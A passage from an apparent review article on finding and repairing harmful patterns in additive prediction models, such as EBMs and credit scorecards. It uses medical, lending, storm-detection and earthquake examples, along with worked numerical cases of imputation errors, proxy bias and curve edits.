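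This makes the treatment explanation more credible than the curves alone would, but other explanations are possible. A very high creatinine level is common in people on long-term dialysis, who differ in many ways from people whose kidneys have just failed, so the two groups might have different death rates even with the same care. The smaller effect of urea nitrogen could mean that treatment improved, or that the model attributed part of its effect to other inputs. The jumps could also come from the type of model, since tree-based models produced jumps even when Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve. Lengerich and colleagues say that establishing the cause would take prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time. They do not report that any hospital changed a threshold because of the curves.

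### Missing values that look like biology

Risk drops suddenly at the average PF ratio because that value was used to fill in missing readings. Chen and colleagues found that 60% of the patients had no recorded value, because clinicians often skip the test when good colour returns to a pinched fingertip. A patient whose ratio really is average, 323.6 in the version of the data that Chen and colleagues used, has impaired lungs, but the model assigns them the same low risk as the mostly healthy patients without a reading.

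This error barely affects overall accuracy, because the model is right about most of the patients at that value. Redrawing the curve would not help, since no single height is right for both groups. Chen and colleagues recommend giving missing values their own code before training.

They also automated the search for such errors. Their detector measures how sharply each curve bends at every bin and marks the most extreme 5% or so. If a marked bin contains the input's average, the detector warns that missing values may have been filled in badly. It flagged 4 of 13 continuous inputs in a set of intensive-care records. One warning was for a small spike in the heart-rate curve that the researchers had missed when they inspected the plots. This suggests that software may be better than people at finding a fault whose shape is known in advance.

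More sophisticated ways of filling in missing values can hide the warning sign. Chen and colleagues tried two methods that predict each missing value from the patient's other readings. The missing PF ratios probably belonged near 1,000, the healthy end of the scale, but both methods filled in values spread between 0 and 800. Healthy patients then lowered the apparent risk of sick ones over a wide range, without an obvious drop at any one value. This made the curve look more natural, even though the model could do more harm.

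Curves can also help explain why values are missing. Chen and colleagues trained EBMs to predict whether a reading was missing. Urea readings were more likely to be missing for patients with a normal temperature, which suggests that doctors order fewer blood tests for them.

Missing values also allow a rare comparison with known answers. The researchers deleted ages from 400 copies of a dataset, at random in half of them and in a way that depended on other inputs in the other half. They repeated this with 10%, 20% and 30% of the ages missing. A test based on the EBM's score for missing values detected between 88.5% and 91% of the non-random cases. An older statistical test, which uses no curves, detected all of them. The EBM test raised fewer false alarms than the older test when 20% or 30% of the ages were missing (0.5% compared with 5.5% to 7%), but more when 10% were missing.

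### Faults that people found by other means

Some recording problems don't show up in a curve. The Glasgow Coma Scale runs from 3, completely unresponsive, to 15. Staff can't properly assess heavily sedated patients, and some intensive-care units enter a 3 for them while others enter 15 or leave the score blank. In *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality in the ICU*, van Schaik, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined a GAM designed to cope with this problem. The model is meant to compare units by their actual deaths relative to the number predicted. A unit that enters many false 3s could look better than it is, because the model would predict more deaths among its patients.

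The researchers treated the GAM and an older model as black boxes and compared their error rates across groups of units. Among surviving patients in the units that recorded the most coma scores of 3, the older model wrongly flagged 35.6% as likely to die, and the GAM wrongly flagged 17.8%. The GAM's rate was 9.8% in the units that recorded the fewest 3s, so it still made more of these errors in the first group. A plot of the coma score would not have shown this difference because it has a single height at 3 for all hospitals, even though they may use that score differently.

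A trial run can also catch a change in measurement like the one in Münster. Since 2020, the CHARTwatch warning system has alerted staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto when a patient on a general ward is likely to die or need intensive care. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes a period of silent testing, when the system ran without sending alerts. During that period, the hospital switched to a more sensitive blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, and the team rescaled the values to match. The silent run also exposed faulty database connections, which no plot of the model would have shown.

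### Are any of these models in use?

CHARTwatch guides care, but it is not a GAM. It calculates a score with splines that can interact, then feeds the score and its recent changes into a logistic regression. In its first 19 months of use, the AUC was 0.76, close to the 0.79 in silent testing. The review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a controlled evaluation of the system with 13,649 general-medicine admissions and 8,470 for comparison. That design can test whether the alerts and the care that follows them help patients, but not whether reading the model's curves made it safer.

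MySurgeryRisk, developed at the University of Florida, is a closer example of an additive model used in practice. According to *Building an automated, machine learning-enabled platform for predicting post-operative complications*, the 2018 version used a GAM, with data on 51,457 patients, to predict complications after surgery, and random forests to predict deaths. *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* describes a later platform that sends predictions to surgeons' phones. This doesn't establish that a GAM produces those predictions, or that anyone found a harmful curve before surgeons received them.

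The recent evidence on EBMs is retrospective. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report an EBM guiding patients' care in routine use. Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used 387,407 emergency visits, the latest from 2019. Sailer, Sari-Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning models for predicting perioperative myocardial injury in non-cardiac surgery*, trained an EBM on operations in Tübingen, Germany, from 2014 to 2021 and tested it on operations from 2022 and 2023. Its AUC was 0.73, higher than that of the other models they tried. They have built parts of the software that would run it in the hospital and plan to deploy and evaluate it later.

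The Tübingen model's curves also can't show which patients it was trained on. Doctors had tested troponin after only 9,824 of 296,928 surgical stays, usually in patients they considered at risk, and the model learned only from those stays. Sailer and colleagues warn that it may not suit low-risk patients in general. They interpret the curves for age, white blood cells and haemoglobin, but their methods include no step in which clinicians remove a curve.

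None of these studies measures how many harmful patterns the reviewers missed, and none follows patients to see whether a removal helped them. The evidence for each case is therefore mostly about what people found and what they did next:

| What people found | Already known? | Possible harm | What they did | Model guiding care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers pneumonia risk | Yes by 2015, from a rule learned in the 1990s | Sending asthmatics home | Rejected the neural network in the 1990s and corrected a simpler model | The 1990s project planned a trial; the 2015 model, no |
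| Chest pain and chronic lung disease lower pneumonia risk | No | Sending these patients home | Called for further investigation | No |
| No recorded heart rates between 38 and 125 | No | Overstating risk if staff begin to record normal rates | Redrew the curve as a demonstration | No |
| Clotting-time curves reflect an old procedure | No | Misjudging patients measured the new way | Removed five curves | No |
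| Risk falls at very high creatinine and sodium | Partly | Less care for severely ill patients | Proposed reviewing treatment thresholds | No |
| Risk drops at the average PF ratio | Not reported | Understating risk for patients with impaired lungs | Recommended a separate code for missing values | No |
| Some units enter a coma score of 3 for sedated patients | Yes | Unfair comparisons between units | Designed a new GAM and compared error rates | No, it compares hospital units |

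## What inspection found in credit models

Lenders used additive models long before machine learning researchers began to promote them. A traditional credit scorecard divides each input into bins, gives points for each bin and adds up the points. For example, a scorecard might give 60 points for no missed payments in the past year, 35 for one and 10 for two or more. The points are rescaled log-odds. If every 20 points double the odds of repayment, the 25 points lost for one missed payment divide those odds by about 2.4.

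A scorecard is therefore a GAM whose curves are steps, like those of an EBM. The main differences are that an analyst chooses the bins and usually keeps the number of inputs small. Tejero (2022), in *Unwrapping Black-Box Models*, describes a typical credit model with ten inputs that overlap little, so that anyone who understands its 11 coefficients understands its whole logic. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), binned scorecards still dominate much of regulated lending. A bank that replaces its scorecard with an EBM may gain accuracy and save its analysts some work, but its scorecard was already readable.

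Scorecards can be harder to read than they look. In *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring*, Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2018) explain that analysts often combine the raw inputs into new ones, by slow trial and error, before they fit the model. The weights are exact, but the meaning of the new inputs is unclear. On mortgage data from the Spanish bank BBVA, a model with such inputs was right for 77% of borrowers, compared with 72% for one that used the raw inputs. But 77% of the borrowers repaid, so predicting that everyone would repay would have been just as accurate as the better model.

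### Giving reasons for a refusal

Lenders have a legal reason to prefer additive models. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to tell refused applicants why they were refused, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed in 2022 that this still applies when lenders use machine learning. Several European rules also require banks to understand the logic of their credit models.

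A lender can easily produce reasons for a refusal from an additive model by ranking the terms by how much each adds to the predicted risk, but the ranking depends on what the lender compares the applicant with. Suppose a recent missed payment adds 0.5 to an applicant's log-odds of default and a short credit history adds 0.4, both relative to the average applicant. The missed payment is then the main reason. But if the lender compares the applicant with the lowest point on each curve, and those points are −0.1 and −0.6, the missed payment adds 0.6 and the short history adds 1.0, so the short history becomes the main reason. Both rankings describe the model exactly. Two equally accurate models can also divide an effect differently between overlapping inputs, which would lead to different reasons for the same applicant.

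Reasons also help applicants find errors in their records. A quarter of consumers in a US Federal Trade Commission study found mistakes in their credit reports that could have changed their scores. A reviewer can't see from a curve that a lender has recorded somebody else's missed payment under an applicant's name.

### Curves that fall where they should rise

People who review credit models often know in advance which way a curve should go. For example, a longer payment delay should not make a borrower look safer. Doctors often have no such firm expectation for a blood test curve, so a bad curve should be easier to recognise in a credit model than in a medical one.

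In *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, Chen and Ye (2022) found curves that broke the rule that predicted risk should not fall as a payment delay gets longer. They trained a neural additive model on a public dataset of bills and payments from April to September 2005 for 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card customers, 22% of whom defaulted. In the data, the default rate rises as the latest payment delay goes from zero to three months, then falls at four months. The model's curve for that delay starts to fall after two months, and its curves for the delays in July and May fall more steeply.

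Chen and Ye suggest two causes. Lenders often sell old debts to collection agencies, which pursue borrowers aggressively, and customers with very bad records may be missing from the data because they can no longer get a card. The dataset doesn't record either, so nobody can test these explanations. If debt collectors are the cause, debt collection plays the same role here as intensive care did in the asthma example. Chance may also play a part, since only 65 customers had delays of more than four months.

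This is the clearest harmful-looking pattern in the published credit studies, but the researchers didn't need the model to find it, because they had first seen the fall in a plot of the raw default rates. They then trained a version whose curves could not fall. It was just as accurate, so the original shape was not needed for accuracy.

Reviewers' expectations are partly moral. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) argues that a recent missed payment should count for more than an old one even if the data suggest the opposite, because people deserve some forgiveness for past mistakes. By that standard, a curve can show a real association and still be unacceptable. Bad curves are easier to identify this way, since a reviewer only has to compare them with a rule, but a violation of the rule isn't evidence of a data error.

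### A fault that no single curve shows

Checking the curves one at a time can miss unfair treatment. Chen and Ye also trained a model on 120,969 borrowers from the public dataset "Give Me Some Credit", which counts how often each person was 30–59, 60–89, and 90 or more days late with a payment. All three curves rose, as they should, but the curve for 30–59 days was steeper than the one for 60–89 days. A borrower who was a month late could therefore have improved their score by waiting another month to pay.

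A later paper, *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023), shows that the problem can remain even if an analyst forces the curves into the right order. In the corrected model, the contributions to predicted risk are:

| Number of late payments | 30–59 days late | 60–89 days late | 90 or more days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

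The values rise in every column, and longer delays have higher values in every row. A borrower with one late payment of each kind has a total of 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. If the shortest delay had lasted another month, the borrower would have two payments in the middle column and none in the first, for a total of 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4. On the log-odds scale, this drop of 0.5 means that paying later would cut the predicted odds of default by about 39%.

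This happens because the second late payment in a column adds much less than the first. A first delay of 30–59 days adds 0.8, while a second delay of 60–89 days adds 0.3. The paper proves that if the curve for the more serious kind of delay flattens out completely, an additive model can keep the right order only by ignoring the less serious kind. Avoiding the problem requires a term that depends on several counts jointly. A reviewer who checked the three curves separately would have approved the model. To find the fault, the reviewer would have had to compare particular borrowers.

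### Lending Club and a puzzling heat map

Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, used loans from Lending Club, an American company that matched borrowers with investors online until 2020. They trained models on loans up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from August 2015 to December 2018. About 20% of borrowers defaulted. With all 87 inputs, an EBM had an AUC of 0.674, slightly better than XGBoost at 0.669 and logistic regression at 0.665.

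The EBM's curves for single inputs looked sensible, since risk rose with loan size and fell with income. But the heat map for the same two inputs showed a higher risk for people with small loans and high incomes than for people with large loans and low incomes. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that the model predicts a higher chance of default for the first group, which contradicts basic financial sense.

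That conclusion doesn't follow from the heat map alone, because the model adds the heat map to the two curves. Suppose a small loan and a high income each subtract 0.3 from the score, while a large loan and a low income each add 0.3. If the heat map adds 0.1 for the first combination and subtracts 0.1 for the second, the totals are −0.5 and +0.5. The model would still rate the first group as much safer. The heat map would only mean that two good signs together lower the score slightly less than the sum of their separate effects, which is plausible. Schwartz and colleagues do not report the totals, so this may be a false alarm, which is easy to raise when one input appears in several plots.

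They then simplified the model. They ranked the inputs by their Shapley values in XGBoost and found that adding more than ten brought no substantial improvement. They also tried including up to nine heat maps, which raised the F1 score by at most 0.4%. This score combines the share of defaults that a model catches with the share of its predicted defaults that are correct. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that lenders can sometimes leave heat maps out. In a version with 20 inputs, replacing some of those that correlated highly with a higher-ranked input raised the AUC from 0.6720 to 0.6725.

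Leaving out terms that nobody can interpret is reasonable if so little is lost. But nothing suggests that the discarded terms would have harmed borrowers. The proposed method allows for expert opinion, but the reported changes came from calculations of accuracy and correlation. Cutting the inputs to ten could even do harm. Chang and colleagues found that models with few inputs can be unfair to small groups, and Schwartz and colleagues measured accuracy only for borrowers as a whole.

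### Lending to companies

Analysts used a trade credit insurer's records on European companies to estimate what a readable model costs a lender. They trained models on data from 2019 and tested them on data from 2020 to 2022, with 44,151 to 61,406 credit exposures in each test year. They kept only the models that met European Central Bank requirements, such as sorting borrowers into at least seven risk grades, and simulated investing €100 in every company that a model accepted. The best black box, a neural network, earned 0.14 to 0.21 percentage points a year more than the best additive model, or €140,000 to €210,000 on every €100 million lent. The gap disappeared when they compared the additive models only with black boxes built from decision trees.

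The analysts also used expert judgement to smooth 10 of the EBM's 35 curves so that each could only rise or only fall, which left accuracy and returns about the same. One was the curve for retained earnings, the profits a company has kept, which should lower its risk. The analysts worried that, for instance, a few defaults among companies with little debt could make low debt look dangerous. The precaution was sensible, but they did not trace any of the odd shapes to a data error or a bad loan. The insurer also kept the details of the inputs confidential, so outsiders can't judge most of the corrections.

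Michael Jacobs, who works on credit models at the American bank PNC, viewed EBMs less favourably. *Benchmarking alternative interpretable machine learning models for corporate probability of default* (Jacobs, 2024) compared four models, each with eight inputs, on 157,353 quarterly observations of large North American companies from 1991 to 2015. About 1% of the observations preceded a default. The EBM's AUC fell from 0.987 on the training data to 0.951 on the test data, the largest drop of any model, which suggests that it had fitted noise. The EBM was also less robust than logistic regression when Jacobs added random noise to the inputs.

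Jacobs calls the EBM's patterns the "most aberrant" of the four. For example, as consumer confidence improved, the EBM's predicted risk first rose, then dropped suddenly and stayed flat, while logistic regression showed the steady fall Jacobs expected. One way of ranking the EBM's inputs also put a company's debts first, while two others put its liquid assets first.

The odd curve for consumer confidence probably comes from fitting individual quarters. Confidence is the same for every company in a given quarter, so the 157,353 observations contain only about 100 different values of it, from a period with two recessions, and an EBM has enough bins to fit them individually. The curve's error bars could still look narrow, because each subset of the data would include companies from nearly every quarter. A reviewer would be right to distrust the plot, which is a point in favour of inspection.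 But Jacobs did not repair the curves, and concluded that the small gains from newer models may not justify using them where supervisors must approve a model.

The gains over logistic regression vary a lot between datasets:

| Test AUC | Logistic regression | Additive model | Black-box model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.736 | 0.789 (neural additive) | 0.789 (neural network) |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.779 | 0.800 (neural additive) | 0.800 (neural network) |
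| Lending Club | 0.665 | 0.674 (EBM) | 0.669 (XGBoost) |
| Large companies | about 0.954 | 0.951 (EBM) | 0.968 (neural network) |

(Jacobs prints 0.9958 as the AUC of logistic regression, which is also its accuracy. The percentages in the text imply about 0.954.)

### Where the curve ends

Banks also use credit models for stress tests, which estimate how many borrowers would default in a severe recession. *Interpretable machine learning for default risk prediction in stress testing* describes an EBM for a real credit-card portfolio, meant as a benchmark for checking an existing model. The EBM was about as accurate as logistic regression while using one-fifth of the data, and analysts spent less time preparing its inputs.

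Plain EBMs have a serious weakness in credit modeling because each curve stays at the height of its last bin outside the range of the training data. If unemployment never rose above 10% in the training data, the model predicts the same risk at 14% as at 10%. A linear model that adds 0.1 to the log-odds for each percentage point would add 0.4 between 10% and 14%, which raises the odds of default by about half. The benchmark used a version that addresses this limitation, and that version responded more to economic conditions than the logistic model did. The benchmark reports no harmful curves. A reviewer can easily overlook the flat end of an EBM's curve because nothing on the plot looks wrong. To catch the problem, the reviewer has to know that the bank will use the model beyond that point.

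### Auditing somebody else's score

Additive models can also help outsiders examine a secret scoring model. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) uses a dataset of people's characteristics, scores and actual outcomes. It trains one additive model, the mimic, to predict the score and another to predict the outcome. Both models have the same form and inputs, so the auditor can subtract one curve from the other. If the mimic's curve is higher at some value of a characteristic, the score seems to overstate the risk of people with that value.

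The method gave correct results when Tan and colleagues already knew the answer. The mimic recovered the correct weights of 3, 1 and 1 for a published score of how likely people stopped by the New York police were to have a weapon. For a Chicago police score, it gave no importance to the eight inputs, including race and sex, that the police said they did not use.

Tan and colleagues then audited Lending Club's risk ratings for loans from 2007 to 2011. Borrowers with a mortgage were riskier in 2007 and 2008, around the American housing crisis, than in later years. The outcome model added up to 0.2 to their log-odds of default, which raises the odds by about 22%, while the mimic showed a much smaller effect. The researchers suggest that Lending Club was slow to update its ratings as conditions changed. But some delay was unavoidable, because the outcome model learned from loan results that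 nobody knew when Lending Club rated the loans.

The audit did not report discrimination by Lending Club. Its account of the ratings is only approximate, because the mimic's typical error was about 2.5 points on a scale from 2 to 36. An auditor can read the mimic's curves exactly, but they describe the mimic rather than the score, so Rudin's objection to separate explanations applies to them.

The approximation was worse for COMPAS, the reoffending score. In the mimic, COMPAS appeared to rate Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than their outcomes justified. But the mimic's typical error was 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Tan and colleagues also found that people with hard-to-predict scores tended to have hard-to-predict outcomes too, which suggests that the data lacked something important that COMPAS used. The apparent racial bias could partly reflect that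 missing input.

### Has inspection stopped a harmful loan model?

There seems to be no documented case in which reviewers found discrimination or a data error in a curve and stopped or changed a loan model before a lender used it. The falling curves for Taiwanese cardholders are the closest example, but they came from a public dataset that was 17 years old when Chen and Ye published, and no bank was about to use the model.

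The lack of published cases is weak evidence that inspection never catches harmful patterns in credit models. Banks check their models privately and have little reason to publish their mistakes, so a successful review could easily go unreported. Bank reviewers have also examined scorecards for decades and have probably caught many weights with the wrong sign. Without records of what they flagged and what happened afterwards, nobody can tell how many harmful patterns they caught or missed, or whether EBM curves would have helped them catch more.

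### How a sensible curve can stand in for a protected group

Lenders often leave characteristics such as race and sex out of their models. Chen and Ye dropped sex, education, marital status and age from the Taiwanese data, and the AUC of their neural network did not fall. Tan and colleagues warn that leaving out protected characteristics does not prevent bias, because the remaining inputs can carry the same information. Removing them spreads the bias over many correlated curves, where it is harder to see.

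Suppose a lender has 1,000 past borrowers, half in group A and half in group B. In group A 10% defaulted, compared with 20% in group B, perhaps because earlier lenders charged group B more interest. In the past two years, 20% of group A and 80% of group B have moved house. Within each group, people who have moved are no more likely to default than the rest.

The lender leaves group membership out of the model. Of the people who have moved, 18% defaulted, compared with 12% of those who have not, so the curve for moving house rises by 0.48 on the log-odds scale. Moving predicts default in this example only because people who have moved are more likely to belong to group B. A reviewer would probably still find the curve reasonable, since frequent movers might have less stable finances. If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 15%, it refuses 80% of group B and 20% of group A.

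To find such problems, Tan and colleagues recommend putting the protected characteristic back in for the audit. An outcome model with both inputs would show a flat curve for moving and a rise of 0.81 for group B, which reveals where the association comes from. The mimic would be misleading, though, because the lender's score depends only on moving. The mimic's curve for the group would therefore be flat, which Tan and colleagues would take as a sign that the score is not biased. Comparing the two models would even suggest that the score is too lenient towards group B. The simplest test needs no curves and compares refusal rates between the groups, but the lender must know who belongs to which group.

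The ten most important inputs in the Lending Club EBM included renting a home, living in New York and having no recorded length of employment, all of which deserve this kind of check. Each might reflect a real difference in risk, stand in for age or race, or do both, and the height of its term would look the same in every case.

### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

Credit data also lack repayment outcomes for rejected applicants, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. No plot shows this gap. The BBVA mortgage data contain 1,328 loans in Mexico, all to borrowers the bank had considered creditworthy, and Lending Club's data likewise cover loans it financed. A model trained on such records describes approved borrowers, but the lender wants to use it on all applicants.

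Suppose 1,000 people with low incomes and 1,000 with higher incomes apply for loans. Loan officers approve everyone with a higher income, and 8% of them default. Among the low-income applicants, they approve only the 200 with large savings, and 5% of these default. Of the 800 they refuse, 25% would have defaulted. The records don't include savings.

In a GAM trained on the approved loans, a low income lowers the log-odds of default by 0.50. Among all applicants, it would raise them by 1.12, because 21% of the low-income group would default if everybody got a loan. If the lender replaces its loan officers with the model and approves everyone in the low-income group, it will expect 50 defaults and get 210. More records of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise, as with condition A in the constructed hospital example.

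In this example a reviewer might at least notice that the curve slopes the wrong way. If the loan officers had been slightly less strict, the curve could have sloped the right way but far too gently, and nobody would have had a reason to question it.

The opposite mistake, refusing people who would have repaid, is even harder to notice. The lender never sees them repay, so the error doesn't show up in its data or its accuracy figures. The lender could detect it by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and accepting that some of them will default.

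## Repairing a model after a bad curve is found

A reviewer who finds a harmful curve still has to repair the model without causing new harm. There are four common repairs:

- *Deleting the term.* The analyst sets every height on the curve to zero. In a centred model, this gives everybody the average contribution from that input.
- *Redrawing part of the curve.* The analyst chooses new heights for some bins and keeps the rest.
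- *Forcing the curve to rise or fall throughout.* The analyst can adjust the finished curve, or make the training algorithm reject any step that breaks the rule.
- *Retraining without the input.* The analyst removes the input from the data and fits all the other curves again.

Deleting or redrawing a curve doesn't change the other curves, but retraining the model can change them and bring the harmful pattern back.

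### Two correlated inputs

In the constructed hospital example, 5% of the 200 patients with condition A died after intensive care, and 10% of the 800 other patients died after ordinary care. Suppose the records also show that 180 of the patients with A and 20 of the others take a drug for A. The drug has no effect on the risk of death. A fully trained GAM with both inputs gives patients with A a score 0.75 lower than other patients, and its curve for the drug is flat.

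If the analyst deletes the term for A, the model predicts a risk of 8.7% for everyone. If the analyst instead retrains the model without A, it uses the drug as a substitute. Among patients on the drug, 5.5% died, compared with 9.9% of the rest, so the new curve lowers the score of anyone on the drug by 0.63. The model still treats nine in ten patients with A as low-risk, even though A no longer appears in any plot.

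The usual way to force a finished curve to rise is isotonic regression. Wherever the curve drops, this method replaces the heights on either side of the drop with their average, weighted by the number of patients, and repeats until no drops remain. For example, if four bins hold 100, 100, 300 and 100 patients and have heights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, the new heights are 0.1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The repair raises the score of the 300 patients in the dip but lowers the score of the 100 patients just before it.

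The term for A has only two values, so isotonic regression flattens it, which is the same as deleting it. If the analyst imposes the rule during training instead, the algorithm leaves the term for A at zero and lowers the curve for the drug, as it would if A were missing from the data.

| Repair | Patient with A on the drug | Patient with A not on the drug | Other patient not on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
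| None | 5.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Delete the term for A, or force it to rise after training | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Retrain without A, or force its term to rise during training | 5.5% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Redraw the term for A from outside knowledge | 20.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Only redrawing the curve makes the model predict the true risk that patients with A would face without intensive care, but the analyst can't get that number from the records. Deleting the curve removes the false reassurance, but the model still understates their risk by more than half.

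InterpretML's developers have seen constraints imposed during training fail in this way, and they have sometimes applied isotonic regression after training instead. InterpretML's *Interpretable Classification* uses a single command to make a trained model's age curve rise throughout.

Deletion can also leave part of a pattern behind. If training had split the effect into −0.45 for A and −0.30 for the drug, deleting the term for A would leave the drug's −0.30 in the model. Hegselmann and colleagues ran this risk when they removed 18 plots in Münster but kept other curves for some of the same measurements.

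Retraining is better when the model should keep the information but get it from another input. With the duplicated blood test, an EBM gives each copy about half of the effect. Deleting one copy's curve leaves the model with about half the correct slope, while retraining on the other copy restores the full slope. Deletion is safer when the pattern itself is the problem regardless of which input carries it, as with A. In either case, the analyst can check the repair without looking at any curves, by comparing the average predicted risk of patients with A before and after the repair.

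### Doctors and data scientists as editors

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program that lets users select part of a curve and drag, flatten, smooth or delete it. The program immediately recalculates the model's accuracy, either for everyone or only for the people affected by the edit. It also shows which other characteristics are unusually common among those people.

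A physician on the team used it to edit a model that predicts whether a child will receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data covered 26,564 children. The curve for body temperature had a small dip between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down, and therefore started treatment too late for the model to count it. The team flattened the dip because it could make sick children look healthier than they were.

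Other edits depended on which mistakes the physician preferred. Predicted risk fell when a child's blood pressure was very low, although low pressure can be a sign of sepsis. The physician edited the curve to keep predicted risk high there and accepted that faulty readings might cause more false alarms. The curve also rose suddenly at very high pressures, probably because of faulty readings, but the physician left that rise because it could only add false alarms. Wang and colleagues say they might instead edit a model for prostate cancer screening to reduce false alarms, because they do more harm there.

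The physician's knowledge also prevented a bad repair. Replacing the breathing-rate curve with a straight line would have made it tidier but removed a plateau at moderately fast rates. Those rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who usually don't need treatment for sepsis.

The team then repaired the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues. They deleted the asthma term, smoothed the jump in risk at age 86, and raised the risk of the oldest patients to match that of slightly younger ones. In a sample of 5,000 patients, the last edit lowered accuracy by only 0.0004, or two patients. Both had survived, but the edited model predicted that they would die. The edit affected only 28 people, disproportionately women, so the two errors amounted to 7% of that group. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the effect of an edit on so few people, and the sample came from the model's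 training data.

Wang and colleagues also gave GAM Changer to seven data scientists, along with a model that predicted whether Lending Club borrowers would repay. The predicted chance of repayment rose as a borrower's debt went from 0% to 3% of income, and one suggested task was to raise the score for people with little debt. Five participants thought the original shape made sense because people with no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one wanted to ask a finance expert first, and another kept the trend but smoothed its bumps.

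One of the two who raised the score argued that other inputs, such as the number of open accounts, would account for inexperience. That would be a good argument for retraining, but a manual edit leaves the other curves unchanged, so they account only for what they had already learned.

### Edits to storm and earthquake models

Experts in other fields have published their models' accuracy before and after editing them. Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, trained an EBM to find overshooting tops in satellite images. Overshooting tops are domes of cloud that rise above the flat top of a thunderstorm and often accompany severe weather. The model used the brightness, texture and temperature of each pixel.

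The brightness curve had a spike at low values. The team first attributed it to shadows cast by the domes, but the images showed that it came from small, low clouds and other dark areas, so they flattened the spike. They also stretched the texture curve and shifted it down, so that rough cloud counted more toward a detection and smooth cloud counted against one.

| | Before editing | After editing |
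|---|---|---|
| Pixels marked by the model | 28,850 | 63,179 |
| Share of labelled pixels it found | 7.0% | 14.4% |
| Share of marked pixels that were correct | 51.9% | 48.7% |
| Heidke skill score (0 = no better than chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.119 | 0.216 |

These figures can't show whether the edits helped. The labels mark strong storm activity in general, so a perfect detector of overshooting tops would miss most of the labelled pixels. The edited model also marks more than twice as many pixels as the original, and lowering the original's threshold would also have made it mark more. Mitchell and colleagues don't consider these scores the best way to judge the model, and they call for a set of hand-labelled images.

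Researchers editing a model that detects overshooting tops in storm images found that too much fine-tuning made performance worse. They advise against large edits based on a single image, and recommend checking the validation data only after a first round of changes. Some errors could not be fixed because other storm features are as cold, bright and rough as overshooting tops, and the model had no input that could separate them.

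Editing the earthquake model of Hsiao and colleagues clearly reduced its accuracy. The model uses data from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, to predict where the ground will spread sideways. Its groundwater curve lowered the predicted risk where the water was less than 0.7 metres deep, although shallow groundwater makes spreading more likely. Only 21 training sites had such shallow groundwater, and the ground had spread at two of them.

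The team fitted smooth S-shaped curves to the parts of the groundwater and shaking curves that they trusted, and drew a single step for distance to the river. In three heat maps, they then replaced the cells that differed most from what the new curves implied. Accuracy on the test sites fell from 80% to 75%, and the AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected 56 predictions and made 109 others wrong.

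The ground did not spread at one site that was 90 metres from a river and shook strongly. The original model predicted this correctly because one heat map subtracted 3.7 from the score. The edited map added 3.2 instead, and this change of 6.9 multiplied the predicted odds of spreading by about 1,000, which made the prediction wrong. Hsiao and colleagues defend the new prediction because the reasoning behind it agrees with physics. They suspect the original model was using the inputs it had to make up for missing information, such as soil type.

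If they are right, the original pattern is useful in Christchurch but could fail in a city with different soil. The edited model might do better there, but they tested it only on the same earthquake. Their edits to the heat maps may also have caused some of the new errors. They filled the edited cells by adding the two single-input curves and rescaling the result, so those cells partly repeat effects that the model already adds through the curves.

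### What it costs to force a curve in one direction

Credit analysts can often require a curve to only rise or only fall instead of redrawing it by hand. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) measured how much such rules worsen a model's performance on five public datasets. The models were boosted trees from three software packages, not GAMs, so the rules applied to the whole prediction. For each dataset and package, Koklev trained one model with the rules and one without, on the same data. The paper reports the percentage by which a performance measure worsens, so a fall in AUC from 0.80 to 0.79 is a loss of 1.25%.

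| Dataset | Training cases | Inputs with a rule | AUC cost | Brier score cost | AUC cost with the rules reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Polish companies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% | about 3.7% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |

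(The Brier score is the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes. The first two cost columns are averages over the three packages, and the last is for XGBoost only.)

Sensible rules barely reduced accuracy on the two largest datasets. Similarly, the analysts who smoothed 10 of an EBM's 35 curves under European rules lost little accuracy. The loss was much larger for the Polish companies, where Koklev imposed many rules on a fairly small dataset. Reversing all of those rules made the loss only about 1.6 times as large, so some of the original rules may also have fitted the data poorly.

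Reversing the rules lowered accuracy on the German data, but the loss was not statistically significant because the test set had only 300 people. An analyst with a small dataset could therefore impose a rule in the wrong direction and see no clear drop in accuracy.

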